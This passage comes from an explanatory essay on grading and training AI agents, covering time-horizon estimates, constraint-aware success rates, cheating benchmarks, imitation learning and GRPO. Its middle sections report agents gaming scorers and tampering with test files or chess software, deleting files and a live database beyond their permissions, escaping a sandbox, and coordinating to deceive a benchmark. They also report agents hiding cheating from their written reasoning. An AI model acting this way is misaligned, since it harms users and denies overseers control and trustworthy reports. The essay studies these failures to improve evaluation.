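An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but lacked the data to test this. If so, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimated, and its figure for recent growth would be too low. METR also thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know a project, which is a bias in the other direction.

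### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

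ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Their fullest version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks don't have to be equally hard. They fitted the curves to some families of tasks and tested the predictions on the rest. The flexible curves predicted success better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, though some of the differences were small.

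In METR's task set, difficulty for agents was nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. A 20-minute task is therefore not much harder for an agent than a 5-minute one. Agents needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the chart exaggerates progress between 3 and 30 minutes.

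The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability, α, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart seems to be a good record of which models are more capable and by how much, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

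## Does it matter how the agent reached the goal?

An agent can cancel the right airline booking and still do the job badly. It may have canceled without the customer's consent, or opened a stranger's profile and read out that person's address. A grader that only compares the booking records with the expected ones will pass both runs.

An agent can reach its goal and still do damage that can't be reversed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. The agent made the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by changing the file that records the result.

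A sandbox is meant to make an agent's mistakes as harmless as wrong answers on a static test, but it can fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

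### Success under constraints

A grader can take the rules into account by giving credit only to runs that do the task and break none of them:

success under constraints = runs that did the task and broke no rule / all runs

Suppose testers run an airline agent 100 times, with these results:

| | No rule broken | Rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Task not done | 15 | 5 | 20 |
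| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The ordinary success rate is 80 percent, but the success rate under constraints is 60 percent. In the 20 percent of runs that reached the goal but broke a constraint, the agent might have cancelled the right booking without waiting for confirmation.

The agent followed the rules in 75 percent of runs, but that figure means little alone because an agent that does nothing rarely breaks a rule. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, therefore classifies each run as successful, safe but incomplete, or unsafe. In this example, 60 runs would be successful, 15 safe but incomplete, and 25 unsafe. A pilot can take over from an agent that stopped safely, but may not be able to undo an unsafe agent's actions.

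Testers also have to decide whether a failed attempt to break a rule counts as a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) reports success with and without constraints, and counts a violation only if the forbidden action took effect. If the software blocks the action, the benchmark logs the request and the run can still pass. This is a fair way to measure damage, but a less useful way to predict what the agent would do with weaker safeguards.

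### How often do successful runs break a rule?

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in business web software. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer's record, and another requires it to keep new code repositories private even if the user wants them public. The agents can read the rules at every step.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no rule broken |
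|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

On average, about 38 percent of the completed tasks involved a violation. WebVoyager's score fell the least when these tasks were excluded, but Levy and colleagues think this is because it rarely got far enough for the rules to apply. Agents completed 18.2 percent of tasks without a violation when one rule applied and 7.1 percent when five or more did, although their completion rate ignoring violations barely changed.

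These figures are dated, since all three agents used GPT-4o. They may also overstate the violations. The benchmark compares an agent's message with a template to check whether the agent asked for consent, so it could reject a clear request that is worded unexpectedly.

More recent results vary a lot between settings. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that only 10 of 189 successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks broke a rule. A forbidden change usually makes the final database wrong as well, so the ordinary grader already fails most of these runs. In an earlier set of airline runs, Google's Gemma 4 26B without safeguards broke a rule in 17 of 98 successes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking tasks, 71 of 570 successful runs broke a rule.

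In 26 of those 71 AgentDojo runs, the rules prohibited the action the user had asked for. No agent could both complete such a task and obey the rules, so a score for success under constraints can't reach 100 percent unless the designers count a refusal as the right result.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes despite improper conduct. Its authors reviewed all 32 airline runs by GPT-5 that a model judge had labeled this way, and confirmed 30. The most common faults were offering compensation or taking actions that the rules didn't permit, followed by misstating the rules on cancellation or insurance. Even if the run passes, a customer who is wrongly told that her insurance covers something may later act on that information.

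### How much harm did the violation do?

A count of violations treats a small slip and a disaster alike. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the consequences are:

compliance = runs without a violation / all runs

harm severity = 1 − average weight of the worst violation in each offending run

The weights are 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Despite its name, a higher harm severity score means less harm. The two scores combine into

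safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

The airline agent above broke a rule in 25 of 100 runs. Suppose the worst violation was low in 16 of them, medium in 8 and high in 1. The average weight is (4 + 4 + 1)/25 = 0.36, so harm severity is 0.64 and safety is 1 − 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.91. An agent that broke rules in 9 of 100 runs, with a high-severity violation each time, would also score 1 − 0.09 × 1 = 0.91. An airline would want to tell these two agents apart, so the separate scores are more useful than the combined one.

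On the 26 airline tasks without known faults, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the full record of each run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and cases where the agent let a customer get around the rules. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most capable model from each company had the highest compliance. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Most violations were of low or medium severity, though the language model doing the checking may have made mistakes.

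Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They treat it as a hard limit instead, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 99 percent of runs and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent, so its safety score is 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

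Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model classified 17.2 percent of them as involving destructive actions and rated 3.4 percent of all the complaints as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The complaints are unverified, and people rarely post about runs that went well, so these percentages aren't failure rates. About 6 percent of the complaints were about reward hacking and 43.4 percent were about overeagerness, so a test that checks only for cheating would miss much of what users complain about.

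### How often do agents cheat?

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, so deleting the file counts as cheating.

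| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but neighbouring models are hard to rank. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a pattern. A model would score 8 percent whether it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the rest, or cheated occasionally in all of them. Developers could look for the cause much more easily in the first case.

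Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted part of a simulated system. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested tried it in some runs. A Chinese news report on the study, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives attempt rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 60, too close to GPT-5.4 to say which model cheats more.

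These rates can't be compared with Gray Swan's, because AISI counts attempts, uses hacking tasks and has a different definition. The fall from 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol therefore doesn't measure progress. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions and on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled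 "rejected". Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' work, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave in a team.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Testers can detect cheating more easily when a task is impossible to do fairly, because any agent that passes must have cheated. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they had no chance of beating. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it interfered with the game's software in 88 percent of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to do so in 36 percent of 123 runs.

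AISI once accidentally made a task impossible by misconfiguring one of its hacking tests. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

An impossible task shows what an agent does when its only honest options are to lose or to report that it can't finish. Such tasks are worth testing because users sometimes ask for impossible things, but agents will probably cheat more often on them than on tasks they can do. In the chess experiment, the instruction to win also arguably didn't rule out interfering with the game, an objection testers can avoid by stating the rules clearly.

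*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to tasks from Terminal-Bench so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on people or model judges to spot the cheating. The program can't detect other shortcuts the agent finds, so cheating may be more common than the results show.

### Should the grader look at the path?

The main argument for grading only outcomes is that many routes to a goal are legitimate. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a test, T-Eval, that scores how closely an agent's next tool call matches the expected one at each step, so an agent that found a quicker route would lose marks.

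Rules about procedure can have the same problem. *MANTRA* (2026) tests whether agents follow written procedures, and none of the six models tested reached very high compliance. In 76 percent of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent left out a tool call that the procedure required, either on its own or before or after another step. The missing call could be an identity check, which is serious, or a lookup that the agent skipped because it already had the information, which may be good judgement even if it breaks the procedure.

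Outcome grading works best when the final state records everything that matters. The low violation rate in one set of τ²-bench runs shows that a full database comparison can come close to this ideal. But the final state doesn't reveal whether the agent lied to a customer, looked at private data, failed to ask for consent, or copied a solution instead of working it out. Trajectories often contain that evidence. AISI reviews them by hand before publishing its capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

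Reading the record doesn't always reveal cheating, though. The models in AISI's study often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI and CAISI both acknowledge that their automated reviewers miss cases too. None of the agents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the collection. But such a collection can only include incidents that someone noticed, so it would leave out any agent that hid the evidence well.

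A trajectory can also look fine when the result is bad. The command that deleted the other team's file may look like any other deletion to a reviewer who doesn't know that the team was using the file. And an agent can follow every rule without getting the customer her refund.

Grading the result and grading the path conflict much less if the grader checks the path only for what the job requires or forbids, such as getting the customer's consent or revealing other people's private details. The agent can then still take a route the designer never considered.

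## Why is imitating experts not always enough?

A recording of an expert's run makes a poor answer key because many other runs are just as good, but an agent can still learn the job from it. An airline could record its best employees handling cancellations and train a model to respond as they did. This method, called imitation learning, needs no reward. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), it is typically faster and cheaper than reinforcement learning, which may need thousands or millions of steps of practice. Demonstrations also convey skills that are hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

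### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats every decision in the recordings as a separate prediction exercise. The model reads the history h up to that point and gives a probability to the action a that the expert took next. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = − average of ln π(a | h)

over all the recorded decisions. If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 90 percent, that decision adds 0.11 to the total before averaging. At 50 percent it adds 0.69, and at 1 percent it adds 4.6, so the loss is harshest on confident mistakes.

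Language models already use this logarithmic loss when they learn to predict text, so developers can clone an expert with ordinary fine-tuning. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies this method to web agents, using a stronger model as the expert and averaging the loss over the tokens (pieces of words) in the expert's responses.

### States the expert never reached

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to drive in a video game. A person drove around the track, and the program learned to predict the steering angle from the image on the screen. It soon drove off the road. It had predicted the person's steering almost as well on new images as on the ones it trained on, so the model wasn't too simple and hadn't just memorised its examples.

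The person had stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings rarely showed the road from other angles. Once the program made a small error, it saw the road from one of those angles, steered worse, and drifted further. This mismatch between the states a learner trains on and the states it reaches by its own actions is called distribution shift. An airline agent could have the same problem. If no employee in the recordings ever cancelled the wrong trip, the agent has no example of what to do if it cancels one.

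Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the learner's average error rate on the states the expert visits, and T the number of steps in the task. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. In the worst case there is no way back, and leaving the path costs every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Therefore

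expected steps lost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

Suppose the learner makes an error in 0.1 percent of steps and can never recover. It is still on course after t steps with probability 0.999ᵗ, so the expected number of steps lost is

(1 − 0.999) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999ᵀ)

| Task length | Steps lost with no way back | Steps lost with immediate recovery | The bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
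| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Lengthening a task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the loss if the learner cannot recover from a mistake, but only doubles it if the learner recovers immediately.

The bound is about twice the actual loss on the shorter tasks because the errors in this example are spread evenly across the steps. If they all fell on the first step, the learner would go wrong there in 10 percent of 100-step runs and lose all 100 steps each time. The average loss would then be 10 steps per run, which equals the bound.

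### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task, and clone the recordings.
2. Let the resulting policy do the task, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states. The answers are only training labels, so they don't change what happened in the run.
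4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the learner drifts to the edge in one round, the next round's training data will show how the expert steers back from there. Keeping the old examples stops the learner from forgetting how to drive in the middle of the road.

DAgger's guarantee has the form

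extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states that the learners visited. The new quantity, u, measures recoverability as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can always get back on course within about five steps, u is about 5, and an error rate of 0.1 percent adds about half a step in a 100-step task and one step in a 200-step task. But if the wrong action deletes the only copy of a database, no expert can undo it, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

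Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering to imitate. The driver trained by plain imitation kept falling however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike. Bagnell puts the rate at three or four falls per lap. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell.

In a Super Mario game, a player trained only on recordings of an expert, in this case a planning program, often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get past one from right beside it. A player trained with DAgger learned to do this because it had gotten stuck there in its own early attempts.

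DAgger helped much less in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter. Cloning identified 83.6 percent of letters and DAgger 85.5 percent. The learner's guess at the previous letter was the only part of its next input that it could affect, so a mistake could do little harm to later guesses. All three tests used simple linear models, so the gaps could be larger or smaller with a modern neural network.

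Developers now use similar methods with language-model agents. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes "on-policy expert corrections", in which the learner starts a task and an expert continues from where the learner stops. Either way, an expert has to be available during training, which is a drawback when the expert is a person.

### Does cloning have to get worse on longer tasks?

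In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that it doesn't, under certain conditions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with high probability

lost reward ≤ constant × R × ln|Π| / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose between, and R is the most reward a run can earn. The length of the task doesn't appear anywhere. If the expert sometimes varies its actions, the guarantee shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n, but the task's length still doesn't appear.

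The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The learner minimises the logarithmic loss over whole demonstrations.
- One of the policies it can choose matches the expert exactly.
- It uses the same parameters at every step, so |Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task.
- The total reward has a fixed limit. A pass-or-fail task satisfies this because R is 1 however long the task is.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step constant as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra instead hold the number of demonstrations constant, and a longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from.

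In the earlier example, suppose a learner has an error rate of 0.1 percent after training on a certain number of 100-step demonstrations, and any error fails the task. It fails about 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent of runs. If the task has 200 steps, the same number of demonstrations contains twice as many decisions, which could halve the error rate to 0.05 percent. The learner would then still fail about 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent of runs. Counting passes instead of lost steps removes one factor of T from the bound, and the extra training data removes the other.

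Both factors return if the assumptions about parameters and reward fail. If every step needs its own separately learned rule and earns its own reward, ln|Π| and R each grow in proportion to T, so their product grows with T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves a lower bound of this kind that holds even if the learner may ask the expert about the states it visits. Foster, Block and Misra also found that, under their own assumptions, asking the expert can't improve on the worst case. DAgger is therefore most useful when mistakes are recoverable, but a worst-case guarantee must also cover tasks where they aren't.

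The experiments supported the theory. On a simulated walking robot, the gap between the learner and the expert didn't grow with the length of the task, and on an Atari game it shrank slightly.

How far this reassurance applies to real agents depends mainly on two of the assumptions. Sharing parameters helps when later steps resemble earlier ones, as in walking, but it helps less when later steps need a new skill. The assumption that the learner can match the expert exactly is demanding, and in 2015 Bagnell called it "generally far too strict" for machine learning. It fails when a small model copies a much larger one, or when a human demonstrator can see things that a robot's camera can't.

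### Experts who slip

Sriraman and colleagues ask why, if cloning is already optimal in theory, training on the learner's own states so often works better in practice, even when the learner and the expert have the same architecture. They answer that real experts make mistakes. In their model, the expert usually takes the intended action but does something else with probability η, and the learner has to match what the expert intended.

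If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow roughly in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the length of the task. With slips in 5 percent of steps (η = 0.05), this factor is about 170 for a 100-step task and about 28,500 for a 200-step task. Intuitively, only about one in 170 of the 100-step demonstrations would contain no slips. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only as a power of T.

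One experiment used a language model as the expert on a mathematics task. Raising the model's temperature from 1 to 4 made it much more erratic. Learners that consulted the expert about their own attempts did about as well as learners that cloned it when the expert was reliable, and far better when it wasn't. The main theorems assume that the learner knows how often and in what way the expert makes mistakes. Trainers rarely know this, but Sriraman and colleagues extend part of the result to cases where the learner doesn't have that information.

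### When actions are continuous

An airline agent chooses between distinct words and tools, so it can match the expert's choice exactly. A driver chooses a steering angle, and a learner that steers 12.31 degrees when the expert steers 12.30 has barely erred but hasn't matched. A learner can therefore stay extremely close to the expert and still almost never match exactly. The guarantees for discrete actions rely on exact matches, so they don't apply to continuous actions like steering.

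*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs much worse cases. Over T steps, the learner's error when it acts is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times its training error, until the error reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, even though the effect of a small push on these systems dies away by itself. If the system can be unstable, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid it.

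A simplified version of their argument shows where the exponential comes from. Let x be the distance from the expert's path, and u the learner's correction. At each step

next x = 1.05x + u or next x = −1.05x + u

depending on which of two systems the learner is in. The expert never leaves the path, so x is always zero in the recordings and the two systems look identical. Suppose the learner corrects in proportion to the deviation, with u = kx. Setting k to −1.05 removes the deviation completely in the first system but multiplies it by −2.1 in the second. The safest choice is k = 0, and even then the deviation grows by 5 percent at every step. After 100 steps, an error of 1 millimetre has become 13 centimetres.

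Simchowitz and colleagues also trained a neural network by cloning on one of their constructed systems. As training went on, its prediction error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. Someone who checked only prediction error would have kept training and made the policy worse.

These are worst cases designed to be difficult, so they don't contradict the good results on the walking robot, whose actions are also continuous. The exponential lower bound for stable systems applies only to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on that state. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning works, and errors compound only to a limited degree, if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states.

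Trainers can create that spread deliberately. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording is enough to keep errors from compounding exponentially. The expert has to correct the disturbances, so the recordings include recoveries, and trainers don't have to consult the expert again after each round of training.

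In systems that are stable by themselves, imitation can be enough if the policy commits to several actions at a time before observing again, a technique called action chunking. A common explanation is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that made a new decision at every step, but from an older observation, did about as well, which casts doubt on this explanation.

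### What demonstrations leave out

Even if errors never compounded, imitation would have other limits, such as the supply of experts. A typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours, so recording 1,000 demonstrations would take about 1,600 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Labelling every state the learner reaches, as DAgger requires, would take even more expert time. The kart driver could supply 20 laps of steering in a little over an hour, but an expert reviewing an agent's half-finished expense claim has to read the whole history before suggesting the next step. Copying a stronger model takes less expert time, provided that one exists and is good at the task.

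More recordings of the same kind may also add little, because experts seldom make mistakes and so rarely show how to fix them. An employee who never cancels the wrong trip, for example, won't show how to reinstate it. Trainers can ask experts to start from a situation that has already gone wrong, but the trainers have to guess which of these situations the learner will reach.

Experts also differ in how they do a job. If half of them pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average steering angle will hit the tree. *Physical AI* treats this as a separate problem from distribution shift, with its own solution, a policy that can represent several distinct strategies. The survey also warns against blaming every failure on imitation itself, because human recordings have been enough to solve some tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison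 could not.

An agent that copies an expert perfectly performs only as well as the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning isn't generally meant to produce better solutions than the expert's, although a trained network may run faster or handle larger problems than an expert program can. An agent can do slightly better than an unreliable expert if it learns what the expert intended and so makes fewer slips, or if trainers discard recordings of failed runs. But if no employee has thought of a quicker way to find a booking, the recordings give the agent no reason to prefer one.

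Finally, an agent can match most of an expert's words and still fail the task. Developers typically train agents to imitate only the tokens that make up the expert's actions, but *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* also includes the expert's written reasoning and gives every token equal weight, whether it is filler or part of the action. If an expert's response has 50 tokens and one of them determines which booking to cancel, an agent could match the other 49 and cancel the wrong booking.

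| | Probability given to each of the 49 other tokens | Probability given to the deciding token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 50% | 0.024 |
| Model B | 95% | 99% | 0.050 |

Model A has less than half the loss of model B, but it picks the wrong booking half the time. Model B phrases things a little differently from the expert but almost always cancels the right trip. The airline would want model B, despite its higher loss.

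Bagnell makes the same point about driving, where the aim is to avoid crashing rather than to reproduce someone's steering. He suggests replacing the expert's preferred action with an estimate of its "cost-to-go", roughly how hard it would be for the expert to recover after each action the learner might take. A slight wobble would then count for little on a straight road and a great deal at the edge of a cliff. According to *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), methods that try different actions from the states a learner visits, and score them this way, can even improve on an imperfect expert.

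## What does reinforcement learning add, and at what cost?

An agent trained only to copy an expert never observes the results of acting differently. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets it try other actions and learn from the results, but this requires a reward, which for most agents comes from the kind of grader that benchmarks use.

Software agents usually train on repair tasks like those in SWE-bench. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the typical reward, which is 1 if the agent's repair passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. If a faulty repair passes the tests during training, the agent becomes more likely to do the same thing again, whereas in a benchmark it would only distort the score.

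### One update, worked through

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024, or a variant of it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the update compares each run with the group's average. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

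advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent attempts the airline cancellation eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so

advantage of a passing run = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

advantage of a failing run = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update raises the probability of every action in the two passing runs and lowers the probability of every action in the six failing ones. Leaving out some refinements, such as a cap on how far one update can move a probability, training reduces

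loss = − average of [advantage × ln π(a | h)]

This is the behaviour cloning loss with a weight on each action. In cloning, the actions come from an expert and every weight is 1. Filtered imitation can use the agent's own runs, with a weight of 1 for passing runs and 0 for failing ones. GRPO gives failing runs negative weights, so the agent learns from failures too, and it collects new runs after each round of updates.

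Suppose five of the six failing runs opened only the Denver booking and cancelled it, while the sixth opened both bookings but wrongly told the customer that her insurance didn't cover illness. One of the passing runs also needlessly searched for new flights.

| Action | Passing runs | Failing runs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the customer's ID | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Open the second booking | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
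| Cancel the Denver trip | 0 | 5 | −2.89 |
| Search for new flights | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |

Training doesn't change how likely the agent is to ask for the ID, because it did so in every run. The agent becomes more likely to open the second booking and less likely to cancel the Denver trip, as the airline would want. But it also becomes more likely to repeat the pointless flight search, just because that search happened in a run that passed.

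### Which action earned the reward?

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With enough runs, the pointless search will appear in failures about as often as in successes, and its weights will average out. But that takes longer when a single reward covers a long run. Runs averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens in the training of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a pair of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

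Golubev and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can reward intermediate results, such as passing some of the tests, although an agent may then learn to collect these rewards without finishing. They can train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how promising each step is. They can also start several runs from the same halfway point, so any difference in results must come from later actions. Xiaomi instead compares the solutions within each group, so two runs that both pass the tests can still get different rewards.

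Credit assignment doesn't help if no run succeeds. When all eight runs in a group fail, or all eight pass, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. An agent with a 1 percent chance of success gets a group with both passes and failures only 8 percent of the time. This rises to 57 percent for an agent with a 10 percent chance of success, and 99 percent for one with a 50 percent chance. Long tasks make the problem worse. An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right, and can't repair its mistakes, completes a 100-step task 0.6 percent of the time, so it learns nothing from about 95 percent of its groups.

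Developers usually discard groups that provide no training signal and choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks the agent had never solved and those it already solved about two thirds of the time.

### AlphaGo and WebGPT

Imitation can supply those first successes. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. After this practice, the network won more than 80 percent of its games against the version trained only by imitation. A year later, AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level without any human games. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) attributes this result to the rules of Go, which provide a perfect grader. A beginner playing itself also wins about half the time, so it always gets some reward, whereas an agent attempting an expense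 claim may get no reward at all.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early agent that answered questions by searching the web, is evidence that imitation can work well without RL. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people doing the task, and trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted preference beat plain imitation in 68 percent of comparisons, while RL with the same preference model did so in 58 percent. But selection requires 64 attempts at every question, while RL does most of its extra computation once, during training.

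### Can practice replace a stronger teacher?

Golubev's team, mostly at the company Nebius, trained a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model to repair software. At first it solved 11.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, often failing because it wrote badly formatted commands. The team ran it ten times on each of 7,249 other tasks, kept 6,548 successful runs, and trained the model to reproduce them. This raised its score to 20.5 percent.

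Filtered imitation also prepared the model for RL by raising its pass@10 from 31 to 43 percent. The team used groups of ten runs, so more tasks could then produce a learning signal. A first stage of RL raised the score to 35.7 percent, and a second stage, with harder tasks and twice as many turns, raised it to 39.0 percent.

The first stage also helped on newer tasks, raising the score on a May 2025 set from 22.5 to 36.5 percent. After the second stage, the May score slipped to 35.0 percent and the June score rose only slightly, from 31.2 to 31.7 percent, so the second stage may have helped only on the main benchmark.

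Other teams got similar scores by training their models to imitate stronger ones. Golubev and colleagues list two such models, SWE-agent-LM and Skywork-SWE. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports another, trained to imitate runs by DeepSeek-V3.

| Agent | Parameters | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | 72 billion | Its own successes, then RL | 11.4% | 39.0% |
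| SWE-agent-LM | 32 billion | Copying a stronger model | 14.3% | 40.2% |
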